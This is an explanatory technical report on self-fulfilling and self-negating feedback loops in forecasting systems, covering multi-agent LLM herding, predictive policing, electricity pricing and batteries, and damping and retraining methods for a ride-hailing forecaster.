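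Accurate information can cause the same crowding. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports tests in which agents sent jobs to two servers, one of which had recovered from a failure. In one test, nine agents remained, and the recovered server could take six jobs while the other could take two. When Claude Haiku 5.5 agents saw proof of the recovery, all nine chose the recovered server, leaving the other idle. All five models tested left some capacity unused. Giving each agent a different number, with no instructions on how to use it, spread the jobs better for two of the models. A driver's app could try the same remedy, though it did not work for every model.

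Using more capable models does not reliably solve the problem. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) gave three or four agents the same history of demand for a limited resource and let each decide whether to request a share. Larger models overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%. Random choices would have overloaded it in roughly 26% to 31% of rounds in the set-ups for which the paper gives a figure. The comparison between model sizes did not control for every other difference, and results from groups this small are weak evidence of how a fleet of 500 would behave.

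Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, found the opposite pattern in a self-fulfilling loop. Their agents recommended songs after seeing how many earlier agents had recommended each one. Across 13 models, these counts shifted choices away from the agents' own preferences about four to nine times as much as in an earlier experiment with people, though the people heard the songs and the agents only read the lyrics. Reasoning models shifted less than the others. The disagreement may arise because the two tasks reward different things. An agent choosing a song can avoid herding by trusting its own judgement, but that does not help drivers who all reason alike from the same map.

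## Evidence from police patrols and electricity dispatch

Police and electricity grid operators also act on forecasts, and they show positive and negative feedback more clearly than ride-hailing does. Patrols sent to an area with a high crime forecast can find crime that would otherwise have gone unrecorded, which makes the forecast look right. When a grid operator sets a high price because it forecasts high demand, customers use less electricity, which makes the forecast wrong.

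### Patrols that find crime where they look

Place-based predictive policing software forecasts which small areas of a city will have the most crime, so that police can patrol them. PredPol, one of the best-known products, used a model borrowed from the study of earthquakes. Each recorded crime raises the forecast for its area, as an earthquake raises the risk of aftershocks, and the effect then fades:

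forecast rate = background rate + the sum, over past crimes, of θω × exp(−ω × days since the crime).

Here θ is the total number of further crimes that one recorded crime adds to the forecast, and ω sets how fast the effect fades. Unrecorded crimes add nothing to the forecast.

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) applied this algorithm to drug crime in Oakland, California. They compared police records with estimates of drug use based on a national health survey and a synthetic population of the city. Two largely non-white and low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of Oakland, although estimated drug use was fairly even across the city. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents if it had been run for every day of 2011.

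That result requires no feedback, because the algorithm was reproducing a pattern already in the records. To add a loop, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and they included those extra crimes in later forecasts. The gap between the forecasts for targeted areas and other areas then grew wider than it did without the extra crimes. Lum and Isaac concluded that such software is "predicting future policing, not future crime". But they chose the 20% themselves, so the simulation doesn't show how much extra crime real patrols find.

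PredPol objected that it left drug crimes out of its forecasts because police can enforce drug laws selectively, according to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. The Oakland result is therefore limited evidence about the product as police used it, but the concern remains for other software trained on crimes that are mostly discovered when an officer is present.

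### An urn with two colours

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, reduce the problem to one officer and two districts, A and B:

1. An urn holds a red ball for every crime on record in A and a black ball for every crime on record in B.
2. Each day the police draw a ball, put it back, and send the officer to the district of that colour.
3. The officer finds a crime with a probability equal to that district's crime rate.
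4. If the officer finds one, the police add a ball of the same colour.

Only the district that the officer visits can gain a ball. If the two crime rates are equal, the long-run split of patrols depends on chance and on the balls in the urn at the start. With one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely, so two identical districts could end up with 90% and 10% of the patrols. If the rates differ at all, as in Ensign and colleagues' example of 10% and 11%, the district with the higher rate eventually gets every patrol.

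Suppose a police department divides 1,000 patrols a month between areas A and B in proportion to the crimes recorded in each the month before. A patrol finds a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. If each area starts with 500 patrols, they find 50 crimes in A and 55 in B, so B gets 55/105, or 52.4%, of the next month's patrols. Each monthly update multiplies the ratio of B's patrols to A's by 1.1.

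| Retrainings | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Crimes recorded in A | Crimes recorded in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 55 |
| 1 | 476 | 524 | 48 | 58 |
| 12 | 242 | 758 | 24 | 83 |
| 24 | 92 | 908 | 9 | 100 |
| 48 | 10 | 990 | 1 | 109 |

After two years, B has about eleven times as much recorded crime as A, although its true crime rate is only a tenth higher. When nearly all patrols are in A, the loop gain is 1.1, so moving even a few to B starts the drift. When nearly all are in B, the gain is 0.91, so the system settles there. If the crime rates were equal, the gain would be 1 and any split would persist, as it did for completed trips in the two ride-hailing zones.

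The speed depends heavily on how long the forecaster keeps old data. The original urn never loses a ball, so each new crime changes the forecast less than the one before. If the urn started with 100 balls of each colour, the number of A's balls would typically have to grow about 3.5 billion-fold before B received 90% of the patrols, which would take longer than any police department would last.

Real software usually gives old crimes less weight, so Ensign and colleagues also simulated an urn in which each ball has a 1% chance of disappearing every round. They set the starting balls from Oakland's police records and the true crime rates from the estimates of drug use. The busiest district started with 609 recorded incidents and a randomly chosen one with 7, although estimated drug use was only about 1.6 times as high in the busiest district. Over 1,000 simulated days, the urn moved towards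 sending every patrol to the busiest district, whose correct share was 61%.

### Correcting the count, and what public reports add

The number of crimes that patrols discover depends on both the crime rate and the number of patrols, so the remedy is to divide the crimes discovered by the number of patrols. In the table's row for 24 retrainings, the police would divide 9.2 crimes by 92 patrols in A and 99.9 by 908 in B, which gives rates of 10% and 11%. The next allocation would then be 476 patrols in A and 524 in B, undoing two years of drift in one correction.

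Ensign and colleagues get the same effect by discarding records at random. If B receives 90% of the patrols, the police discard 90% of the records of crimes discovered there and 10% of those from A. This changes only the data that go into the software, so a department could do it without access to the vendor's code. In 300 simulated year-long runs of PredPol, the uncorrected forecasts varied widely from run to run. The corrected ones still fluctuated, but around the right ratio.

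The correction needs patrols in every district. After 48 retrainings, the ten patrols left in A find about one crime a month, so a month with two would double the estimated rate. The correction also assumes that patrols find crime at the true rate wherever they go. If officers watch people more closely because a map marks the area as dangerous, they will find more crimes per patrol there, and dividing by the number of patrols will not remove the difference.

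Crimes that residents report enter the records whether or not an officer is nearby, which holds the loop back. The formula that Ensign and colleagues derive gives B's long-run share of patrols for the same 10% and 11% crime rates:

| Weight on public reports | Weight on crimes found by patrols | B's share of patrols |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 90% | 62.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 53.6% |
| 100% | 0% | 52.4% |

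Even a small weight on public reports prevents a complete runaway here, though only the last row gives the correct share. The remaining error is larger where crime rates differ more. With equal weights, the busier of the two Oakland districts with the most recorded incidents would get about 60% of the patrols instead of 57%.

These figures assume that residents of both districts report the same proportion of crimes. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation of Bogotá in which reporting rates differed between districts. The software marked too few hotspots in districts where victims seldom reported crimes. Correcting for where officers patrolled would not help, because the records are missing because victims did not report the crimes.

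### What the field trials tested

In *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (2015), Mohler, Short and colleagues tested the earthquake-style algorithm with police in Los Angeles and Kent, England. In three Los Angeles divisions, officers received a daily map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. The algorithm drew the map on some days and a crime analyst drew it on others, in random order, and officers didn't know which had drawn it.

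Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, used the trial to look for racial bias. The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. Total arrests in each division did not differ significantly either, but arrests inside the boxes did:

| Division | Arrests in boxes, analyst | Arrests in boxes, algorithm | Arrests per 100 crimes, analyst | Arrests per 100 crimes, algorithm |
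|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

Brantingham and colleagues attribute the extra arrests to the algorithm's better choice of boxes, which contained two to three times as many reported crimes. This is plausible, but if patrols add crimes to the record, dividing arrests by recorded crimes would hide part of the effect.

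The trial is good evidence that, over several months, this algorithm did not shift arrests towards minorities compared with analysts in the same divisions. It cannot show whether arrests were biased under both methods, as Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge. They also disclose that two of the three, Brantingham and Mohler, co-founded PredPol and were its directors.

The comparison did not test the feedback loop. Because the method changed from day to day, crimes recorded on the algorithm's days could influence later maps of both kinds. If the records had drifted, both sides of the comparison would have drifted together. The same problem arises when two forecasters in an A/B test train on shared data. The software also used burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims usually report. Brantingham and colleagues say pessimism may be warranted if a department used arrests or discretionary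 crimes instead.

For crimes like burglary, the loop may even work in the opposite direction. If patrols prevent burglaries, a high forecast lowers the next count. In the Los Angeles trial, patrols following the algorithm's maps reduced crime by an average of 7.4%, compared with 3.5% for the analysts' maps, though the difference was too uncertain to establish which worked better. The effect may be small, since a randomised trial by RAND in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime, according to R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*.

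Semsar and colleagues used real crime records from Baltimore to simulate the longer-term effects over 300 days in eight set-ups. Under PredPol's algorithm, patrols became less evenly spread across neighbourhoods in all eight. The same often happened under older hotspot methods, which map where past crimes were densest. PredPol was more accurate on average in seven of the eight set-ups, but inequality usually grew faster under it.

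The drift sometimes went against what the Oakland study would suggest. When the software used only aggravated assaults, patrols tended to shift towards Black neighbourhoods, but when it used all crimes, they shifted towards white neighbourhoods in most set-ups. The imbalance could also shrink for a while when the pattern of real crime changed. The simulation left out any effect of patrols on crime itself, so it could show only the self-fulfilling side of the loop.

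Measuring the loop in a real city would require several years of forecasts, patrol routes and crime records. The Markup (2021) obtained more than seven million PredPol predictions for what it called the first independent effort to examine them in cities around the country. Those data alone cannot show where officers went or what they found because of the predictions.

### Electricity prices that undo their own forecast

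A power grid has to match supply and demand at every moment. Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter (2011), in *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing*, study what happens if households and businesses pay the wholesale price as it changes, and can respond to it. Their model repeats four steps, typically every five minutes:

1. The grid operator forecasts demand for the next interval. A common method simply assumes that it will equal demand in the last one.
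2. The operator sets the price at the cost of producing the last unit needed to meet the forecast.
3. Consumers, or devices acting for them, decide how much electricity to use at that price.
4. Reserve power covers any difference from the forecast, and the actual demand becomes the next forecast.

If the forecast is too high, the price is too, and demand falls below its usual level. The next forecast is then too low, so the price drops and demand rises again. The same cycle can happen if the operator announces the price only after the electricity has been used. Consumers then have to forecast the price themselves, and if they assume it will equal the last one, the equations are identical.

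Whether the swings die out depends on two elasticities. The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which consumption falls when the price rises by 1%. The price elasticity of supply is the percentage by which production rises. Suppose the forecast is 1% too high. Producers need a price increase of 1/(supply elasticity) per cent to produce that much, and consumers respond by cutting their use by

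(demand elasticity) / (supply elasticity) per cent.

This ratio is the size of the loop gain, measured in percentages. Roozbehani and colleagues prove that the market settles if the ratio stays below 1 at every price.

In this example, a grid balances at 4,000 megawatts (MW) and $50 per megawatt-hour, with a supply elasticity of 1. The operator first forecasts 4,400 MW, 10% too high, and so sets a price of $55. The table compares consumers with demand elasticities of 0.5 and 1.2.

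| Interval | Price (elasticity 0.5) | Demand (elasticity 0.5) | Price (elasticity 1.2) | Demand (elasticity 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $55.00 | 3,814 MW | $55.00 | 3,568 MW |
| 2 | $47.67 | 4,096 MW | $44.60 | 4,588 MW |
| 3 | $51.21 | 3,953 MW | $57.36 | 3,393 MW |
| 4 | $49.41 | 4,024 MW | $42.41 | 4,874 MW |

After 20 minutes, demand is within 1% of its balance with the less responsive consumers, but with the more responsive ones it is 22% too high and the swings are still growing.

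The same consumers can cause growing swings at one time of day and not at another. When most power stations are already running, producing a little more electricity may require a much higher price. If the supply elasticity falls from 1 to 0.4 and the demand elasticity is 0.5, the ratio of demand to supply elasticity rises from 0.5 to 1.25, so the swings grow.

The number of consumers who see the price also matters, as the number of drivers reading a heatmap did. If only half of demand responds, an elasticity of 1.2 becomes 0.6 grid-wide, and the unstable case in the table becomes stable. Roozbehani and colleagues also expect little trouble when few consumers participate. They simulated a day in which about 70% of demand ignored the price, and volatility was 2.3 times what it would have been without real-time pricing. In another market, where less than a tenth of demand ignored the price,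 volatility was 51 times what it would have been. The two markets also had different production costs and consumer preferences, so participation doesn't account for the whole difference.

A ratio above 1 suggests instability but doesn't prove it. In one of the paper's examples, the ordinary ratio reaches 2, yet the market settles because part of demand never responds to the price. Roozbehani and colleagues needed a more general definition of elasticity to prove this. In their simulations, forecasting from several past intervals instead of one could calm small disturbances for ratios up to about 3, but it never made the market settle from every starting point once the ratio exceeded 1.05.

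These results all come from theory and simulation. In the model, power lines and generators have no limits, and consumers adjust their use immediately. Real appliances often take time to change how much power they use, which Roozbehani and colleagues expect would make the loop less volatile.

### Batteries that follow the same price

Batteries can respond to a price much faster than most households. In Belgium, companies that buy and sell electricity must keep their trades in balance, and they pay or receive an "imbalance price" for any difference over each 15-minute period. The grid operator, Elia, publishes a provisional price every minute and encourages companies to react to it. The provisional price is a forecast of the final price, which those reactions can change.

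*Herd Behavior in Decentralized Balancing Models* (Bruninx, Decuyper and colleagues, 2026) uses Belgian market data from 2023 to simulate batteries that follow this signal. Each battery charges at full power when the price falls below one threshold and discharges at full power when it rises above another. The thresholds vary with the owners' appetite for risk, but no battery accounts for its own effect on the price or for what the others will do.

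With 200 MW of batteries, the cost of balancing the grid fell by about 12.5%. With more, the savings shrank, and at 450 MW and above the cost was higher than with no batteries, because the batteries overcorrected. For example, if the grid is 150 MW short and every battery discharges, 200 MW of batteries turn the shortage into a surplus of 50 MW, while 450 MW turn it into a surplus of 300 MW. The operator then has to pay for reserves to offset the surplus.

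An operator looking only at the 15-minute averages used for billing would miss this problem. As more batteries joined, minute-to-minute imbalances changed markedly, but the averages stayed nearly the same because surpluses and shortages cancelled out. The problem is also hard to stop, because battery owners still made money above 450 MW and so had no financial reason to stop reacting.

Elia's proposed pricing formulas changed the results only slightly. One bases the price on the average cost of different reserves instead of the cost of the most expensive one. Its less extreme prices triggered fewer reactions, so it performed worse than the others when there were few batteries and better from 300 MW upwards.

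The same problem seems to occur on the live Dutch grid. *aFRR Bidding Strategies for Home Battery Aggregators* describes companies that pool customers' home batteries and use them to profit from changes in imbalance prices. So many did this at once that the system began to oscillate, often swinging between shortage and surplus within a single 15-minute period. Delays in the public signal may contribute. TenneT, the Dutch grid operator, updates the signal every minute, but according to its *Balance delta* page, there is an unavoidable lag of a few minutes, so batteries can respond to a shortage that others have already filled.

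The Dutch account is closer to a documented unstable loop than anything public from ride-hailing, but it does not give a loop gain, which outsiders would struggle to estimate. *Predicting and Publishing Accurate Imbalance Prices Using Monte Carlo Tree Search*, a 2024 paper on forecasting these prices, warns that publishing a forecast may change the final price, but finds reactions to the forecast virtually impossible to measure from public data. It instead simulates them using batteries controlled by AI agents trained to maximise profit.

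Sweden is considering whether to publish such prices. Based on other countries' experience, Energiforsk's *Study on publication of price information for balancing markets* (2026) concludes that reactions to the prices can benefit both companies and the grid, but it also warns of instability and overcorrection.

### How far the comparison with ride-hailing goes

As in ride-hailing, whether the loop reinforces or counteracts the forecast depends on what the forecaster counts. Crimes found by patrols are like completed trips, while crimes reported by residents are more like ride requests in an app. Electricity demand under real-time pricing behaves like lost requests.

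The correction for patrols does not work for trips. In the example with 100 drivers in zone A and 60 in zone B, dividing trips by drivers gives one trip per driver in both zones. The result would be the same whether 100 or 300 people wanted a ride in B, because every driver there is already busy. The urn model avoids this problem by assuming that a patrol's chance of finding a crime does not fall as more patrols arrive, but in a real district that chance must eventually fall.

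The systems also differ in how quickly errors can be detected and how often predictions are updated. Electricity meters record all consumption, so a grid operator can see within minutes that demand differs from the forecast. A ride-hailing platform sees only part of its unmet demand, and a police department may never learn of a crime that nobody reported. The unstable ride-hailing zone took 13 monthly retrainings to reach its largest swings, whereas a grid that updates its forecast every five minutes would make 13 updates in just over an hour.

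Drivers and patrols have to leave one area to serve another, which links the forecasts for different areas. Electricity customers can all cut their use at once, but a battery that discharges now has to recharge later, which adds to future demand. A grid model that leaves out the recharging could be wrong in the same way as an estimate that counts only the immediate effect of sending drivers.

Wrong forecasts also harm different people. Too many drivers in a zone mostly waste their own time and the platform's money, while too many patrols can mean more stops and arrests for residents. A patrol forecast that has settled may therefore do more harm than one that keeps changing.

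## Weakening the loop by slower retraining and limits on action

A ride-hailing platform usually controls both the forecaster and the dispatch program, so it can weaken the loop by limiting either how far each retraining moves the forecast or how strongly dispatch reacts to the forecast. Either limit can stop the swings, but most such limits also slow the platform's response to real changes in demand.

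### Moving the forecast part of the way

Damping means moving the forecast only part of the way to its newly fitted value. If η is the fraction moved, the zone that loses 100 requests an hour without extra drivers follows

f(next) = f + η × (100 + g·f − f).

Subtracting the stable point f* from both sides gives

f(next) − f* = [1 − η(1 − g)] × (f − f*).

The gap shrinks if the number in square brackets is between −1 and 1. For a positive η, that number is below 1 only if g is below 1, and it is then above −1 only if η is below 2/(1 − g).

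With a gain of −1.2, the limit on η is 2/2.2, or 0.91. At η = 0.45 the bracket is almost zero, so the forecast reaches the stable point in one step. When the forecast is 50, the zone loses 40 requests, and moving the forecast 45% of the way from 50 to 40 gives 45.5. Without damping, the same zone ended up alternating between 0 and 100.

The platform doesn't need to know the gain precisely. The noise experiment with 400 zone-hours narrowed the estimate only to between −1.6 and −0.8, but for any gain in that range, a step of 0.45 removes more than 80% of the gap each round. Damping also reduces the effect of sampling errors. At a gain of −0.8, full retraining inflated the forecast's standard error to 1.67 times that of a single sample, while a step of 0.56 reduces it to 0.56 times.

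Slower retraining delays adaptation to real changes in demand in zones where the loop is weak. If the gain is zero and a new stadium raises demand, full retraining catches up in one round, but a step of 0.45 takes eight rounds to cover 99% of the change.

Damping also slows a self-fulfilling loop that would have settled anyway. At a gain of 0.8, a step of 0.5 raises the number of retrainings needed to close 99% of the gap from 21 to 44. Settling such a loop faster requires a step larger than 1. A step of 5 would take the forecast of completed trips from 100 to its stable point of 500 in one retraining. This is risky, because if the true gain were 0.5, any step above 4 would produce growing swings.

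No step size makes a loop with a gain above 1 converge. At a gain of 1.1, a step of 0.1 only slows the growth of the gap from 10% to 1% per retraining. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, prove the general version with a self-fulfilling example in which every sequence of positive steps fails to converge. Their convergence guarantee holds only below εβ/γ = 1, even for self-negating loops, because the sensitivity ε measures the size of the response but not its sign. Damping can therefore make a loop with a gain of −1.2 converge, even though the guarantee doesn't cover it.

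Old data tightens the limit on the step. Suppose the gain is −3, as it would be for the earlier heatmap with 600 readers, and outcomes arrive one round late:

f(next) = (1 − η)f + η(100 − 3 × the previous forecast).

If the data is one round old and each round multiplies a swing by λ, then λ² − (1 − η)λ + 3η = 0. The two solutions multiply to 3η, so both can be smaller than 1 in size only if the step size η is below 0.33. With current data, the limit would be 0.5. At a step size of 0.4, the swings would therefore die out with current data, but they grow by about 10% a round with the older data.

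Damping also works when the forecaster and dispatcher both retrain. When the dispatcher sent 0.6 drivers per lost request, their swings grew by about 10% a round. If both agents move only 45% of the way to their new values, the swings shrink by about a quarter each round. This depends on the two agents' effects having opposite signs, and Mahrous and Di Pietro's reflexivity matrix does not include the signs. If more drivers raised the forecast and a higher forecast brought more drivers, a spectral radius above 1 would mean runaway growth, and damping would only slow it.

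### Penalising large forecasts

A penalty can stop a loop whose gain is above 1. Hardt adds δ times the square of the forecast to the squared error, which makes large forecasts costly. The best fit is then the average outcome divided by 1 + δ:

f(next) = (100 + g·f)/(1 + δ).

Each retraining multiplies the gap by g/(1 + δ), so the forecast settles if δ is large enough to bring this between −1 and 1. For the forecaster of completed trips with a gain of 1.1, the penalty has these effects:

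| Penalty δ | Gap multiplier | Forecast settles at | Trips completed | Retrainings to close 99% of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 500 | 650 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 250 | 375 | 15 |
| 2.2 | 0.34 | 48 | 152 | 5 |

A larger penalty makes the forecast settle sooner but also makes it less accurate. At δ = 0.5 the forecast is 250 while the zone completes 375 trips, and further retraining does not close the gap. The outcome settles at 1 + δ times the forecast, so the platform could multiply the forecast by 1.5 to correct it in its own reports. But the corrected figure can't be sent to dispatch, because that would restore the gain of 1.1.

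Riders may also lose out. When 800 people an hour wanted a ride, the unpenalised forecast grew until dispatch served all of them, provided there were enough drivers. With the penalty, dispatch serves only 375 of them. Whether the penalty is better overall depends on how many riders other zones would have lost as their drivers left.

A penalty of 0.5 would also stabilize the zone with a gain of −1.2, but the forecast would settle at 37 lost requests while the zone actually lost 56. In the same zone, damping brings the forecast to 45.5, which is accurate, so the penalty's bias is justified only where damping cannot work.

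### What a biased forecast is still good for

Hardt describes penalised retraining as recovering the direction of the stable signal, meaning the relative sizes of the outcomes that would occur without the forecaster's influence. Suppose three zones would complete 100, 60 and 30 trips without extra drivers, and each has a gain of 1.1. With δ = 0.5, their forecasts settle at 250, 150 and 75. Although these numbers are wrong, they preserve the zones' order and ratios. The platform can therefore use them to rank zones on a heatmap or divide a fixed number of drivers in proportion, but not to work out how many drivers a zone needs.

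The ranking is reliable only if the gains are similar. If the middle zone had a gain of 1.3, its forecast would settle at 300 and it would rank first. The stable signal may also be the wrong basis for ranking. Completed trips depend on where drivers log on as well as where people want rides. Zones A and B had equal demand, but without repositioning they completed 100 and 60 trips.

When only the ranking matters, Hardt's alternative is normalization, which rescales all the forecasts after each retraining so that the sum of their squares stays fixed. Suppose the stable signal is 80 trips in one zone and 60 in another, and each unit of a zone's forecast adds four trips there. If the first forecasts are in the wrong order, at 60 and 80, there are then 320 and 380 trips, which rescale to forecasts of 64 and 76. The next forecasts are 68 and 73, then 70 and 71, then 72 and 69, so the order is right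 after four retrainings. The forecasts eventually reach 80 and 60, although there are then 400 and 300 trips.

Hardt proves that this works for positive feedback of any strength, if the feedback is equally strong in every zone and the forecasts don't start in exactly the opposite direction to the signal. The method is slower when the feedback is stronger. The basic theorem does not cover self-negating loops.

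### Mixing in old and holdout records

Training on more than the latest round can have much the same effect as damping. If the forecaster fits the average of the last two rounds, then

f(next) = 100 + g × (average of the last two forecasts).

If each forecast is the average of the last two rounds, the forecasts settle for any gain between −2 and 1. In the zone with a gain of −1.2, forecasts starting at 50 move to 40, 46, 48.4, 43.4, 44.9 and 47, approaching 45.5. Averaging the last n rounds moves the lower limit to −n, but the upper limit stays at 1.

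For models with many parameters, *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) proves that training on the average of the last two rounds converges under somewhat stronger feedback. Averaging more rounds did not improve that guarantee. The zone gains more from averaging because its loop is self-negating, so successive errors partly cancel.

Keeping every past record damps the loop with a step size that shrinks each round. This eventually stabilizes the loop for any negative gain, but it makes the forecaster very slow to respond to change. Suppose the zone with a gain of −1.2 has two years of monthly records when a stadium opens. The forecaster would take about 44 more months to close 90% of the new gap.

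Hardt finds a similar slowdown in language models trained partly on text from their predecessors. If half of each round's new text is real and the developer discards old data, the error left over from the first model halves every round. If the developer keeps the old data, the error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, so removing 99% of it takes on the order of 10,000 rounds instead of seven.

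Records from holdout hours, in which dispatch ignores the forecast, weaken the loop more directly. If they make up a share h of the training weight, the forecast follows

f(next) = 100 + (1 − h)g·f.

The gain shrinks by the same percentage as the share, whether it is positive or negative. A share of 25% turns −1.2 into −0.9 and 1.1 into 0.83, so both loops settle. The platform could reach that share by holding out only 5% of its hours and giving each of those records about six times the weight of an ordinary one, though the forecast would then depend heavily on a small sample.

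This also introduces bias. With an original gain of −1.2 and a 25% share, the forecast settles at 52.6, while the zone loses only 37 requests in ordinary hours. Records from before the platform began forecasting would have the same stabilising effect without any loss of service, but they go out of date.

None of these mixtures fills in demand that the ordinary records miss. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining only on cases with observed outcomes can distort the model and undermine the usual guarantee of convergence. In the earlier spiral-down, the forecast fell towards 80 trips although average demand was 100. Damping would slow the fall, but the forecast would still approach 80.

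### When to deploy the next version

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compare two schedules. Greedy deploy updates the model after every record and releases the new version immediately. Lazy deploy makes many updates on records from one version before releasing the next, and waits longer each time. Both reach the stable point if εβ/γ is below 1. To cut the squared distance from that point a hundredfold, greedy deploy needs about 100 times as many records and 100 times as many releases, while one lazy schedule needs only about 10 times as many releases but roughly 1,000 times as many records.

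In simulations, greedy deploy did better when the model had little influence on the data, and lazy deploy did better when the model had a lot. In a simulated credit market where feedback was far stronger than the guarantee allows, lazy deploy did clearly better, and longer waits between releases improved its results further.

That result may not carry over to a platform with a self-negating loop, because the simpler of the two simulations used only self-fulfilling loops. Lazy deploy approaches full retraining as the waits grow, so in the zone with a gain of −1.2 it would produce the same widening swings, with less noise. Greedy deploy would settle, because its small steps damp the loop.

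Collecting more records is also different from waiting for people to finish responding. Brown and colleagues study a schedule that keeps one model in use until the data stop changing, and only then retrains. Take the zone where dispatch has a gain of −0.7 and every ten lost requests deter four people in the next round. Retraining every round gave a combined gain of −1.1 and growing swings. If the platform holds the forecast at f instead, the losses settle at

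(100 − 0.7f)/1.4,

which has a gain of only −0.5. About five rounds are enough for the losses to come within 1% of that level, so retraining every fifth round would stop the swings.

Waiting can also destabilise a loop. When new data were half old data and half response, retraining every round reduced a gain of −1.2 to −0.1. Waiting for the full response would return the gain to −1.2. The platform can tell whether waiting would help or harm by keeping a higher forecast in use for several rounds. Losses drop sharply and then partly recover if waiting would help, but keep drifting down towards their new level if it would harm.

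Brown and colleagues prove that, when both schedules converge, retraining every round generally takes fewer rounds than waiting for people to finish responding to the model before retraining it. Where groups of people respond at different speeds, the two schedules take a similar number of rounds, but waiting needs fewer retrainings. *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (2021) describes an algorithm that simulates the wait, so the model can improve before the response has finished.

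Demand also changes for outside reasons while the platform waits. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) studies greedy and lazy deploy when the model only partly influences the data. The error its guarantees allow grows with the total movement of the stable point, so they are of little use for a city where demand never stops changing.

### Choosing at random among past forecasters

If dispatch sends 50 drivers when the forecast is 50 or more and none when it is lower, the zone has no stable point for damping to reach. The platform can still use the random mixture of past forecasters proposed by Farina and Perdomo. They guarantee that the mixture is stable on average if regret per round shrinks towards zero. Regret is the total error of the forecasts issued minus the total error of the best single model, chosen afterwards and scored on the same records.

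The guarantee can take a long time to become useful. If forecasts and losses both range from 0 to 100, retraining on all past records limits the mixture's average excess squared error to

10,000 × (ln T + 1)/T

after T rounds with one outcome each. After five years of monthly retraining, that is about 850, equivalent to an error of 29 requests. After 1,000 rounds it is 79, or about 9 requests. These are worst-case limits, and the real excess may be much smaller.

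*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives a method for reducing the number of versions a platform has to try. After each trial, the method discards the part of the range that the result rules out. For a single forecast, each trial halves the range. With the 50-driver rule, a forecast of 50 leads to no lost requests, so it was too high. A forecast of 25 leads to 100 lost requests, so it was too low, and 37.5 is also too low. After seven trials, the remaining range is less than one request wide and lies just below 50. The platform then alternates at random between the two sides of the threshold.

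The number of trials grows roughly as d × ln(1/ε), where d is the number of parameters and ε is now the allowed error. For 100 parameters and an error of 0.01, this is about 460 trials, ignoring constant factors, which would take 38 years at one release a month. Farina and Perdomo prove that no method can do much better in the worst case. The method therefore suits a small model, or a platform that can release new versions every day.

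If εβ/γ is at most 1, where ε is again the sensitivity, the platform can replace the mixture of models their method finds with a single model, the mixture's average. This works even when εβ/γ is exactly 1, where plain retraining may never settle. In the zone with a gain of −1, for example, forecasts that alternate between 70 and 30 average 50, which is the stable point.

Both guarantees require a convex loss. The second paper gives a non-convex example in which every mixture falls short of stability by a fixed amount, so the result does not automatically extend to deep neural networks.

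A stable outcome can still be bad. Regret compares models on records already collected, so it doesn't account for the different records another model would have produced. With a gain of 1.1, retraining on all past records would still push the forecast of completed trips up to the limit of 800, but this would take more than 80 retrainings instead of six. Farina and Perdomo also point to worst-case examples in which a stable solution has the highest possible performative risk.

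### Limiting how dispatch reacts

The platform can leave the forecaster alone and make dispatch less responsive. If dispatch sends 25 drivers for every 100 lost requests in the forecast, instead of 60, the gain changes from −1.2 to −0.5. The zone then settles at 66.7 lost requests, compared with 45.5 when the forecaster is damped. The platform loses 21 more riders an hour for as long as dispatch stays weakened, so damping is the better first choice when the platform controls the forecaster. An outside company that only receives the forecasts may not be able to damp the forecaster.

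The results on server queues and road traffic support limiting how agents respond, but no published study appears to have tested such limits on a live ride-hailing platform that retrains its forecaster. The limits' effects in the example zone are easy to calculate.

A cap on the number of drivers sent limits the size of the swings. With a gain of −1.2 and a cap of 30 drivers, losses alternate between 40 and 52 instead of 0 and 100. A cap of 20 stops the swings because dispatch always sends 20, but the zone then loses 60 requests. Caps do the most harm on unusual days. If a concert leaves 200 people without a ride, 30 drivers can serve only 60 of them.

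**A limit on changes** lets the number of drivers sent reach any level eventually. If each new version of the forecaster can change that number by at most three, the swings stay within three drivers, or six lost requests. But if demand doubles and the zone needs 27 more drivers, monthly retraining takes nine months to supply them.

With **a gradual response** instead of a threshold, dispatch could increase the number of drivers steadily from 0 at a forecast of 40 to 50 at a forecast of 60, rather than jumping from 0 to 50 at a forecast of 50. A stable point then exists at 50, with 25 drivers sent. The gain there is −5, so the forecaster still needs a damping step below 0.33. A wider ramp would bring the gain closer to zero but would send drivers to zones with smaller shortages.

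**Staggered updates** keep everyone from changing course at the same time. Brown and colleagues model groups that react to older versions of a model because news reaches them late. A platform could create the same delay on purpose by giving half its drivers each new forecast one round later. In the zone with a gain of −1.2, the swings would then shrink by about 23% a round, the same rate as when the forecaster averages two rounds of data. The stable point would stay at 45.5, but after a real change, half the drivers would follow an outdated forecast for an extra round.

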